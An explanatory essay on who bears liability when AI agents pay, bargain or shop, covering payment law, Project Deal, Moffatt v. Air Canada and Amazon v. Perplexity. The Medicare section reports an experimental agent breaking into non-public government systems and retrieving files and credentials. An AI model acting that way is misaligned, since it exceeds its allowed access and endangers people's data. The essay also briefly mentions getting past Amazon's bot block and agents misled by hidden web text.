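### Is a wrong purchase an unauthorised payment?

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, for example to $50 if she reports a lost card within two business days. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and she receives no benefit from it.

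The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. This exception closely fits the potter's case. In the official commentary's example, a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and the consumer is fully liable.

The regulation defines a "person" as an individual or an organization, so an AI agent is not one. A bank could still refuse the potter's claim, either because the agent is her tool and she therefore initiated the transfer herself, or because the company that runs the agent initiated it and she had given that company access.

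Federal law likewise doesn't treat a credit card payment as unauthorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The buyer may also dispute a charge for something the seller failed to deliver as agreed, but the airline supplied exactly what her agent ordered.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record that someone used the customer's card does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 contain similar rules. A customer whose card is lost or stolen may have to bear up to €50 of the loss in the EU or £35 in the UK, and much more if they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

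The potter's consent covers the payment, not the trip it pays for. If she agreed to pay this airline up to $400, a payment of $380 is within her consent even though the flight leaves on the wrong day. She can rely on a price limit against the bank only if it was part of her agreement with the bank, and an instruction typed into a chat with the agent probably was not part of that agreement.

| What the agent does | United States, debit card | EU and UK |
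|---|---|---|
| Pays $380 for Saturday | Authorised | Authorised |
| Pays $450, with the limit only in the chat | Probably authorised | Probably authorised |
| Pays $450, with a $400 limit that the bank has accepted | Arguable, since the bank knew the limit | Probably unauthorised |
| Pays a stranger because hidden text on a web page misled it | Unsettled | Unsettled, and the bank may allege gross negligence |

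European law also provides refunds for some payments that the customer authorised. She may claim one within eight weeks if the seller initiated the payment, she never approved an exact amount, and the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. This could help with an unexpectedly high hotel charge, but not with a ticket that cost less than her limit.

Mandates signed in advance are also hard to reconcile with the EU's security rules. These usually require a customer's authentication of an online payment to be linked to a specific amount and recipient, and an open mandate may specify neither. Banks already handle subscriptions whose amounts vary, but those payments go to a known seller, while an agent may choose both the seller and the price.

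### Agents that bargain and choose

These rules would matter less if agents nearly always bought the right thing at a good price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of agents with real goods and real money. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them, usually for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers and bargained in Slack, a workplace messaging service, without going back to the employees for approval.

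The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods based on only one run, an all-Opus one. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

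Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. But the stronger model did better in the mixed runs:

- People with Opus completed about two more deals on average.
- For the same item, an Opus seller obtained $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price across all runs was about $20.
- A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. The buyer was the same.

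People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference either.

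The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and nobody had much reason to exploit them. Anthropic also acknowledges that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's advantage if it found better opportunities. Still, because the models were assigned randomly, the participants' own bargaining skill is unlikely to explain the gap. A buyer who sees a price that looks fair cannot tell whether a better agent would have paid less.

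*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied the larger problem of how an agent chooses among many sellers. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents represented customers and others represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. Because everything in the market was synthetic, the researchers could compare each purchase with the best one available.

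The strongest models came close to the best possible outcome only when the search tool gave them ideal results. Their choices became much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

In the potter's case, such an agent might stop at the first airline that offered a seat for under $400. Her limit would prevent a $450 purchase but would not make the agent look for a $310 ticket. Airlines would have a reason to answer quickly instead of making a better offer. Sponsorship can also distort the choice, as it did in Wu and colleagues' test of shopping advisers.

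Both market experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may choose better. But better models will not necessarily remove the gap that Project Deal measured, because sellers can buy better agents too. Simple software can help with the first-offer problem by making the agent collect, say, five offers before it can pay. The buyer can also hide her upper limit from the seller, who might otherwise set the price just below it.

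With those precautions, an agent can reasonably choose candles or a second-hand bike within a small budget. An unusual or expensive purchase depends more on preferences that a short instruction leaves out. In Project Deal, one agent judged its owner's taste accurately but bought him the same model of snowboard he already had, because nobody had told it he owned one.

### Whether the agent should have asked

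Contract and payments law largely settles that the potter, not the airline or the bank, bears the cost of the Saturday ticket at first. It leaves open whether the agent should have asked her before buying it. None of the contract rules above requires the agent to ask, and AP2 lets her choose in advance not to be present for the purchase.

As a rough guide, asking the buyer is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the agent is about to make a mistake the buyer would catch, *L* is the loss from that mistake, and *c* is the cost of asking.

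Suppose the potter would pay $1 to avoid being interrupted, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the fare will rise by $40 before she answers. Asking her costs $5 on average. If a wrong $380 ticket is worthless to her, the agent should ask whenever the chance of that mistake exceeds 5/380, or about 1.3 percent. For a $12 item, the median price in Project Deal, with no risk of a price rise, the threshold is 1/12, or about 8.3 percent. If she can cancel for free, a mistake only causes her the trouble of cancelling, so the agent may as well buy first and tell her afterwards.

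She cannot rely on the agent alone to make this calculation, because an agent that has misread "Friday" will not detect its own mistake. Ordinary code can compare the date on the booking with the date she entered and stop the purchase if they differ. She would then receive a short message that there is a seat on Saturday for $380 but none on Friday for under $400, and she would decide whether the agent should book the Saturday seat or may spend more for a Friday one.

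## Air Canada's chatbot and who pays for an agent's mistake

The potter would probably have to pay for her own agent's mistake, because the airline could not have known that she wanted to fly on Friday. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot made the mistake. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent, but a company that lets an agent promise refunds must also consider who pays when the promise is wrong.

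### A refund that the airline did not offer

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests made after the trip.

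Moffatt bought a flight for $794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for $845.38 (all sums in the case are in Canadian dollars). An airline employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for it on November 17 and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt did not accept the $200 coupon it offered.

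The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things:

1. A duty of care. The airline owed one because Moffatt was its customer.
2. An untrue or misleading statement. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. Negligence. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that the correct rule was on another page, but could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
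4. Reasonable reliance. Moffatt had no reason to think that the chatbot was less trustworthy than the page.
5. A resulting loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a much-quoted phrase that is his wording and not the airline's. He called the argument remarkable and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. If the airline had won on this point, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from.

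The airline also relied on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, totaling $812.02. But the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20.

### How much weight the decision carries

The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000 and was Canada's first online tribunal of its kind, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The decision does not bind any court or the tribunal in later cases, though a judge elsewhere may find the reasoning persuasive.

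The case also leaves open how much care would have been enough to avoid a finding of negligence. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected errors quickly might have had a defence, but Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done either. It also did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the software was probably much simpler than a current language model.

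In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a trial court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. While summarizing a lawsuit for a journalist, ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host. OpenAI had warned users about such errors, and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Moffatt, by contrast, had received no warning and had acted on the chatbot's answer. That answer also concerned Air Canada's own refund rules, which a customer can reasonably expect an airline to know.

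### British guidance and a Californian statute

The UK's consumer regulator largely agrees with the tribunal. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out that the guidance is not legally binding. But a business that breaks the consumer law behind it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

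In one of the authority's examples, which resembles Moffatt's case, an agent that processes refunds sometimes overlooks the seller's extended returns policy. The authority wants someone with appropriate experience to review such exchanges regularly, and it wants the business to correct the agent's instructions quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people.

California legislated against the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada when the governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule therefore applies to the model developer and the software supplier as well as the deployer.

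This does not make any of them automatically liable, because the injured person still has to prove a claim and the defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A deployer that cannot argue "the agent did it by itself" may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, often using the same facts. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies to document how they divide responsibility with their suppliers, because a court may have to compare their fault.

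### Why the loss often stays with the deployer

Suppose an airline buys a customer-service agent from a software supplier, which built it on another company's model. The agent gives 2,000 passengers the wrong refund rule, and each loses $650, for a total of $1.3 million.

| Who claims | From whom | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Airline | The effort of pursuing a small sum |
| Airline | Software supplier | Exclusions and a liability cap in their contract |
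| Software supplier | Model developer | Often similar terms in their contract |
| Passenger | Supplier or developer | No contract with either, so the claim needs another legal basis |

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the terms that usually stop the airline from passing on its loss. Suppliers often provide software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or suitable for the job. Their promises to cover claims by outsiders tend to concern intellectual property, so they don't help with misled passengers. Contracts also commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap whatever remains at the fees the customer has paid. If the airline pays $24,000 a year, the cap would let it recover less than 2 percent of the $1.3 million, even if it overcame every other obstacle.

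These terms are understandable because suppliers do not choose the airline's refund policy or decide which questions the agent may answer, and a $24,000 fee would not compensate them for the risk of a $1.3 million claim. A large airline may be able to negotiate a higher cap by paying more, but the potter will usually have to accept the standard terms.

Another law firm's article, Ashfords' *Agentic AI* (2026), argues that the fairest division will often depend on control, meaning who configured the agent, selected its data and approved the use, and who could have monitored or suspended it. Counting those who *could* have monitored the agent largely avoids Kolt's objection to control as a test, since an airline gains nothing by choosing not to monitor it.

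On this approach, the airline should pay if it uploaded an old refund policy, and the supplier's side should pay if a model update made the agent misread a correct policy. But the contract may not specify whether such an update counts as a change in the service. Ashfords also asks whether a mistake that an agent repeats thousands of times is one claim or thousands. The answer could determine how much the airline recovers if its insurance has a per-claim limit or excess.

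A passenger who sues the model developer directly usually has no contract with it, and negligence law often gives little protection against purely financial losses in such cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers only death, injury, property damage and lost data, so a passenger who overpaid for a ticket would have no claim under it.

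### What insurance leaves out

An airline that cannot pass its loss to a supplier may hope its insurer will pay. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation in advertising. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes all of this cover for harm arising from generative AI.

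A wrong refund rule causes a financial loss, which a general liability policy usually does not cover. The airline would have to rely on insurance for professional errors instead. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that would remove cover for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, both from these policies and from those that protect directors and officers. Insurers choose which exclusions to add, so a deployer needs to read its own policy.

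Some insurers now sell separate cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy might not cover an isolated wrong answer. But an insurer that pays when accuracy falls has good reason to measure it before selling the policy, which many deployers may not have done.

### When the supplier is the defendant

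*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American example of a claim against a supplier. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

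In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed much of the case to proceed. She held that Workday could be liable under anti-discrimination law as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The agent here is the company Workday, so the ruling is consistent with the rule that software cannot be an agent in law. By the same reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable just because an employer used it to sort applications.

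In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Workday denies discrimination, and neither ruling decided whether its tools discriminate.

A liability cap in Workday's contract with an employer does not limit what a job applicant can claim from Workday. A supplier whose product helps make decisions about people therefore cannot rely on such contracts alone for protection, so it has a reason to test the product even if every employer has accepted its standard terms.

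### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI was the developer, deployer and principal, so there was no dispute about which company was responsible for the agent. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

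The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

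OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, in an email to an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

Money was a small part of the matter. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. OpenAI could have paid for the agency's investigation without telling Australians what its agent had done or why they had to wait so long to hear of it. Parliament wanted an explanation, but chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that chief strategy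 officer Jason Kwon flew to Sydney for a hearing on October 6.

Kwon apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact, he said (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). He said that neither reason was good enough and that OpenAI would now notify those affected even with only partial information. It had reported a more recent incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

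Kwon gave the explanation that an accountable human owes, and the changes he described were a partial correction. OpenAI's September email also needed correcting. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later account, reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved from Services Australia.

OpenAI faced only slight consequences. Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to tell the authorities. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations,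 including mandatory reporting. It will also consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

### Is it enough to make the deployer pay?

One view is that the law needs to do little more than make deployers pay for the harm their agents cause. A deployer knows its business better than a regulator does, and it knows what checking costs. If it has to pay for all the harm, it will add checks as long as each extra dollar spent on them prevents more than a dollar of loss. The airline would let its agent answer questions about seat sizes and have people check what it tells customers about refunds, without needing a rule for either.

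When clients' contracts leave them exposed, Clifford Chance advises them to consider withholding high-stakes decisions from agents, and to require human review of actions with legal or financial consequences. It gives this advice because the clients themselves may be liable.

The economist Steven Shavell set out the general argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He also argued that liability gives too little incentive to prevent harm when those responsible cannot pay for all the damage or are unlikely to be sued.

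The potter's company, which has $5,000 in assets, is an example of the first. Suppose its agent has a 20 percent chance of causing customers a $50,000 loss this year, and regular checks costing $4,000 would halve that chance. The checks would prevent an average of $5,000 in harm, so they are worth having. But the company can lose no more than its $5,000, so the checks would save it an average of only 10 percent of that, or $500, and it will skip them if it considers only its own money.

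A lender can protect itself with a personal guarantee, but customers seldom have the chance to ask for one. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge more for an unchecked agent. But it would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover, and many are writing exclusions.

When a loss is spread over many people, an airline may save money by leaving the agent unchecked. Suppose a review costing $100,000 a year would prevent 90 percent of the wrong answers given to the 2,000 passengers, and so $1.17 million of their loss. If every passenger claimed, the review would save the airline far more than it cost. If only 5 percent claimed, the airline would owe $65,000 without the review, and the review would save it only $58,500. The review saves the airline money only if more than about 8.5 percent of passengers claim. Moffatt waited 15 months after applying for the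 refund to win $812.02, and most people would probably have given up.

Collective claims such as Mobley's can narrow this gap, and so can a fine that does not depend on how many customers complain. Both still require somebody to find out about the harm. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. If OpenAI had feared a large claim for damages, it would have had a stronger reason to say nothing. This is an argument for combining liability with a duty to report.

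Money cannot undo some kinds of harm. If the chatbot had wrongly told Moffatt that there were no reduced fares, Moffatt might have stayed in Vancouver and missed the funeral. A job applicant whom software wrongly rejects may receive compensation years later, but will not get back the time they would have spent in the job. And if the agent in the Medicare portal had copied patient records, compensating the patients would not have made those records private again.

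A defender of liability can reply that courts routinely award damages for injury and death, and that large enough awards deter carelessness even if they repair nothing. That is a good argument about deterrence, though courts often award little for a loss such as a missed funeral. But deterrence does not help the person harmed, who needs somebody able to change the decision while there is still time. Moffatt did reach a human at Air Canada, who admitted the chatbot's error in February 2023 and noted it so that the airline could correct the software. Moffatt got the refund only after another year, when the tribunal ordered it.

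## Amazon against Perplexity: whether an outside party may refuse an agent

Air Canada invited customers to use its own chatbot, but Amazon's customers bring agents that Amazon doesn't want. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The agent had the customers' permission to do this but not Amazon's.

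### A browser with an agent inside

Comet works much like Google Chrome and runs on the customer's own computer. Its optional agent is called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, describes what happens when a customer asks it to find something on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page that the browser is showing.
2. It sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
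3. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The browser requests the next page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity itself managed. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says it put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

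On October 31, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued four days later, writing in its complaint that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying and suggested that Amazon had a commercial motive, because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*).

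### Two arguments about one login

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information, causing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Perplexity's argument runs as follows:

1. A customer may enter her own Amazon account.
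2. She may use software to do it. Apple's Safari browser can fill in her address and card details, and nobody thinks that Apple has broken into Amazon.
3. The Assistant is also software, with no intention apart from what she tells it to do.
4. Perplexity's own computers never enter Amazon's. They receive only screenshots from hers.
5. The visitor is therefore the customer, who already has permission.

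Amazon starts from its ownership of the store:

1. The owner of a computer system decides who may enter it, and a customer cannot let in a company that the owner has turned away.
2. The Assistant is more than a browser because it navigates the store autonomously.
3. Perplexity's servers direct those steps, so the steps are Perplexity's acts.
4. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves, and it had told Perplexity to stay out.
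5. Perplexity therefore enters without authorization.

Amazon had a precedent for its claim about ownership. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures combined people's contacts from several social networks on one page, using Facebook logins that users had willingly shared. The court held that Facebook could still revoke Power Ventures' access, and that the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized.

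Neither side's comparison fits perfectly, because Safari doesn't choose which lamp to buy, and Perplexity's servers do steer the Assistant, but only after a customer has given it a task.

### What the courts have decided

| Date | Court | Order |
|---|---|---|
| March 9, 2026 | District court | Bars Comet's agent from password-protected parts of Amazon |
| Soon afterwards | Ninth Circuit | Suspends the ban during the appeal |
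| August 4, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Lifts the ban and returns the case to the district court |
| September 10, 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Rejects Amazon's request to restore the ban |
| By December 1, 2026 | District court | Dismisses parts of an amended complaint and lets other parts proceed |

The district judge, Maxine Chesney, had indicated at the hearing that the decision was a close call. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She thus accepted that Amazon's permission is necessary as well as the customer's. She also accepted that Perplexity was the one entering the accounts.

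The Ninth Circuit disagreed about who was accessing Amazon's computers. Smith treated the Assistant as a tool, and held that the customer accesses them with its help. He noted that in *Power Ventures* the court had simply assumed that the company had accessed Facebook. He also worried that, on Amazon's reading, a shopper who used Comet might have been guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities against liability.

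Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's ruling "shockingly poor", thought the appeals court agreed with him (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). But the court ruled only on who was entering. It did not decide whether the customer's permission would be enough if Perplexity did enter, or whether an agent has to identify itself. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the court was assessing Amazon's likelihood of success, not giving a final judgment. Smith expressly left open what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control over the Assistant, and whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

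The result depends heavily on how the product works. An agent on a remote server could buy the same lamp for the same customer, but the agent's company would then be contacting Amazon itself. Amazon says Perplexity managed the accounts used for "Buy with Pro", which would make that case even harder for Perplexity.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place. On September 21 Amazon changed its case by filing an amended complaint. Ana Maria Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court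 something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. Bonnie Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the judge indicated at a hearing on November 20 that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that by December 1 the judge had dismissed some of the claims but allowed those about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, which does not mean that Amazon has proved them. Treating the iPhone and iPad claims differently would make sense if the mobile version contacts Amazon from Perplexity's servers.

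### Refusing without a court order

Perplexity's victory did not give its agent a right to shop at Amazon. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. It can also block an agent by technical means, without asking a judge.

Amazon refused Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September 2026. According to Constantin, Amazon first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. People who sent Muse to shop there then saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed".

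Under that wording, as under the August ruling, the objection is to the customer's conduct. If it is the customer who enters Amazon, she also breaks its rules by bringing an agent. The potter might win the argument that Comet is only her tool and still lose her Amazon account for using it. She cannot pass on more permission than she has, so an agent with "the user's rights" is bound by any valid limits on them. Whether a court would enforce a particular term against her depends partly on how clearly Amazon showed it to her.

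Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they stay in secure storage. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about taking part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app lists the restaurant's dishes in its own app, whereas Muse goes to Amazon's store for a customer who already has an account there. But in both cases a business may get the blame for a middleman's mistake, so it has a fair reason to want to know when one is involved.

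### How an agent can identify itself

Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Such strings are weak evidence of which software is visiting, because anyone can write "Safari" in one.

A signed web request is much harder to fake. The company behind an agent creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public one. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, uses one such method, Web Bot Auth, to recognise what it calls signed agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first. In *The age of agents*, Jin-Hee Lee distinguishes signed agents, which are directed by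 end users, from verified bots such as search engine crawlers, which are each directed by a single company.

The signature identifies the agent's company but not the user, so the agent also needs a credential, a signed statement about whom it acts for. *Who is the 'I' in AI* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer makes the statement, a holder presents it, and a verifier decides whether to accept it. It recommends that each credential tie the agent to a responsible human and limit what the agent may do, what it may spend and for how long. These limits resemble the payment mandates that Google and Visa have developed.

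They also point out that someone could exploit such schemes by registering an agent, building up a good reputation and then secretly replacing the model behind it. They propose binding the agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model and checking its behaviour over time. These checks would matter to Bank of Bots, which lends based on an agent's payment record. A furniture seller needs them less, since the same buyer pays whichever model placed the order.

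### An order for shelves

Suppose the potter's agent orders shelves for $640. It carries a credential from her bank that gives her name, the agent's public key, a limit of $1,000 and an expiry date. The seller's software checks each part before it accepts the order:

| What the seller checks | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The signature on the order | Whoever holds the agent's key sent this order, and nobody has altered it | That nobody has stolen the key |
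| The bank's signature on the credential | The bank vouched that this agent acts for the potter | That she wants these shelves |
| The limit and expiry date | $640 is within the limit, and the credential is still valid | That the agent hasn't spent the money elsewhere |
| The bank's list of cancelled credentials | The bank had not recorded a cancellation when it last updated the list | That she hasn't changed her mind since |

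If the agent places the same order with a second seller, both checks succeed and the potter owes $1,280, unless the bank keeps a running total or reserves the money for the first order.

This may be enough for a seller that wants to be paid, because the seller has a name, a bank that vouches for it and evidence of a spending limit. But if the seller asks the agent whether the wall is strong enough for the shelves, a valid credential gives the seller no reason to believe the answer.

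A website can block an agent it recognises, so an agent that identifies itself may be turned away while one that poses as Safari gets in. Developers will have little reason to sign their agents' requests unless websites offer something in return, such as access to the checkout or fewer CAPTCHAs.

### What websites do now

In 2026 Cloudflare replaced a blanket block on AI bots with controls that depend on a bot's purpose. SEO Sherpa's *Cloudflare Adds New Ways to Identify and Manage AI Crawlers* describes three categories: search bots, which index pages; training bots, which collect material for AI models; and agents, which act in real time on a person's behalf. For each category, a website can allow the traffic, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. The last option suggests that Perplexity's remark about eyeballs describes a common worry, whether or not it explains Amazon's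 lawsuit.

A website can also set separate rules for each of the leading personal agents, according to Cloudflare's record of product changes, so it could admit ChatGPT and refuse a competitor. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced new default settings for September 15 and, for large customers, a database of known bots and agents called BotBase. Verified bots used to get through automatically, but access now depends on their category, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Many site owners never change the default settings, so a decision at Cloudflare can shut an agent out of shops whose owners have never thought about it.

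The Decoder also reports that in June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that bots had overtaken humans in internet traffic for the first time. He had not expected this until late 2027. His figure includes crawlers and other bots, so a shop cannot use it to estimate how many paying customers it would lose by blocking agents.

CHEQ, which sells tools for managing agent traffic, cites Akamai's warning that sites that block all agents opt out of a way people increasingly shop. It also cites Adobe's finding that visitors referred by AI to American retail sites were about 31 percent more likely than average to buy. But that finding concerns people who follow links from chatbots, not agents, and CHEQ and Akamai both have an interest in selling controls more selective than a complete block.

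### Whose interests a refusal protects

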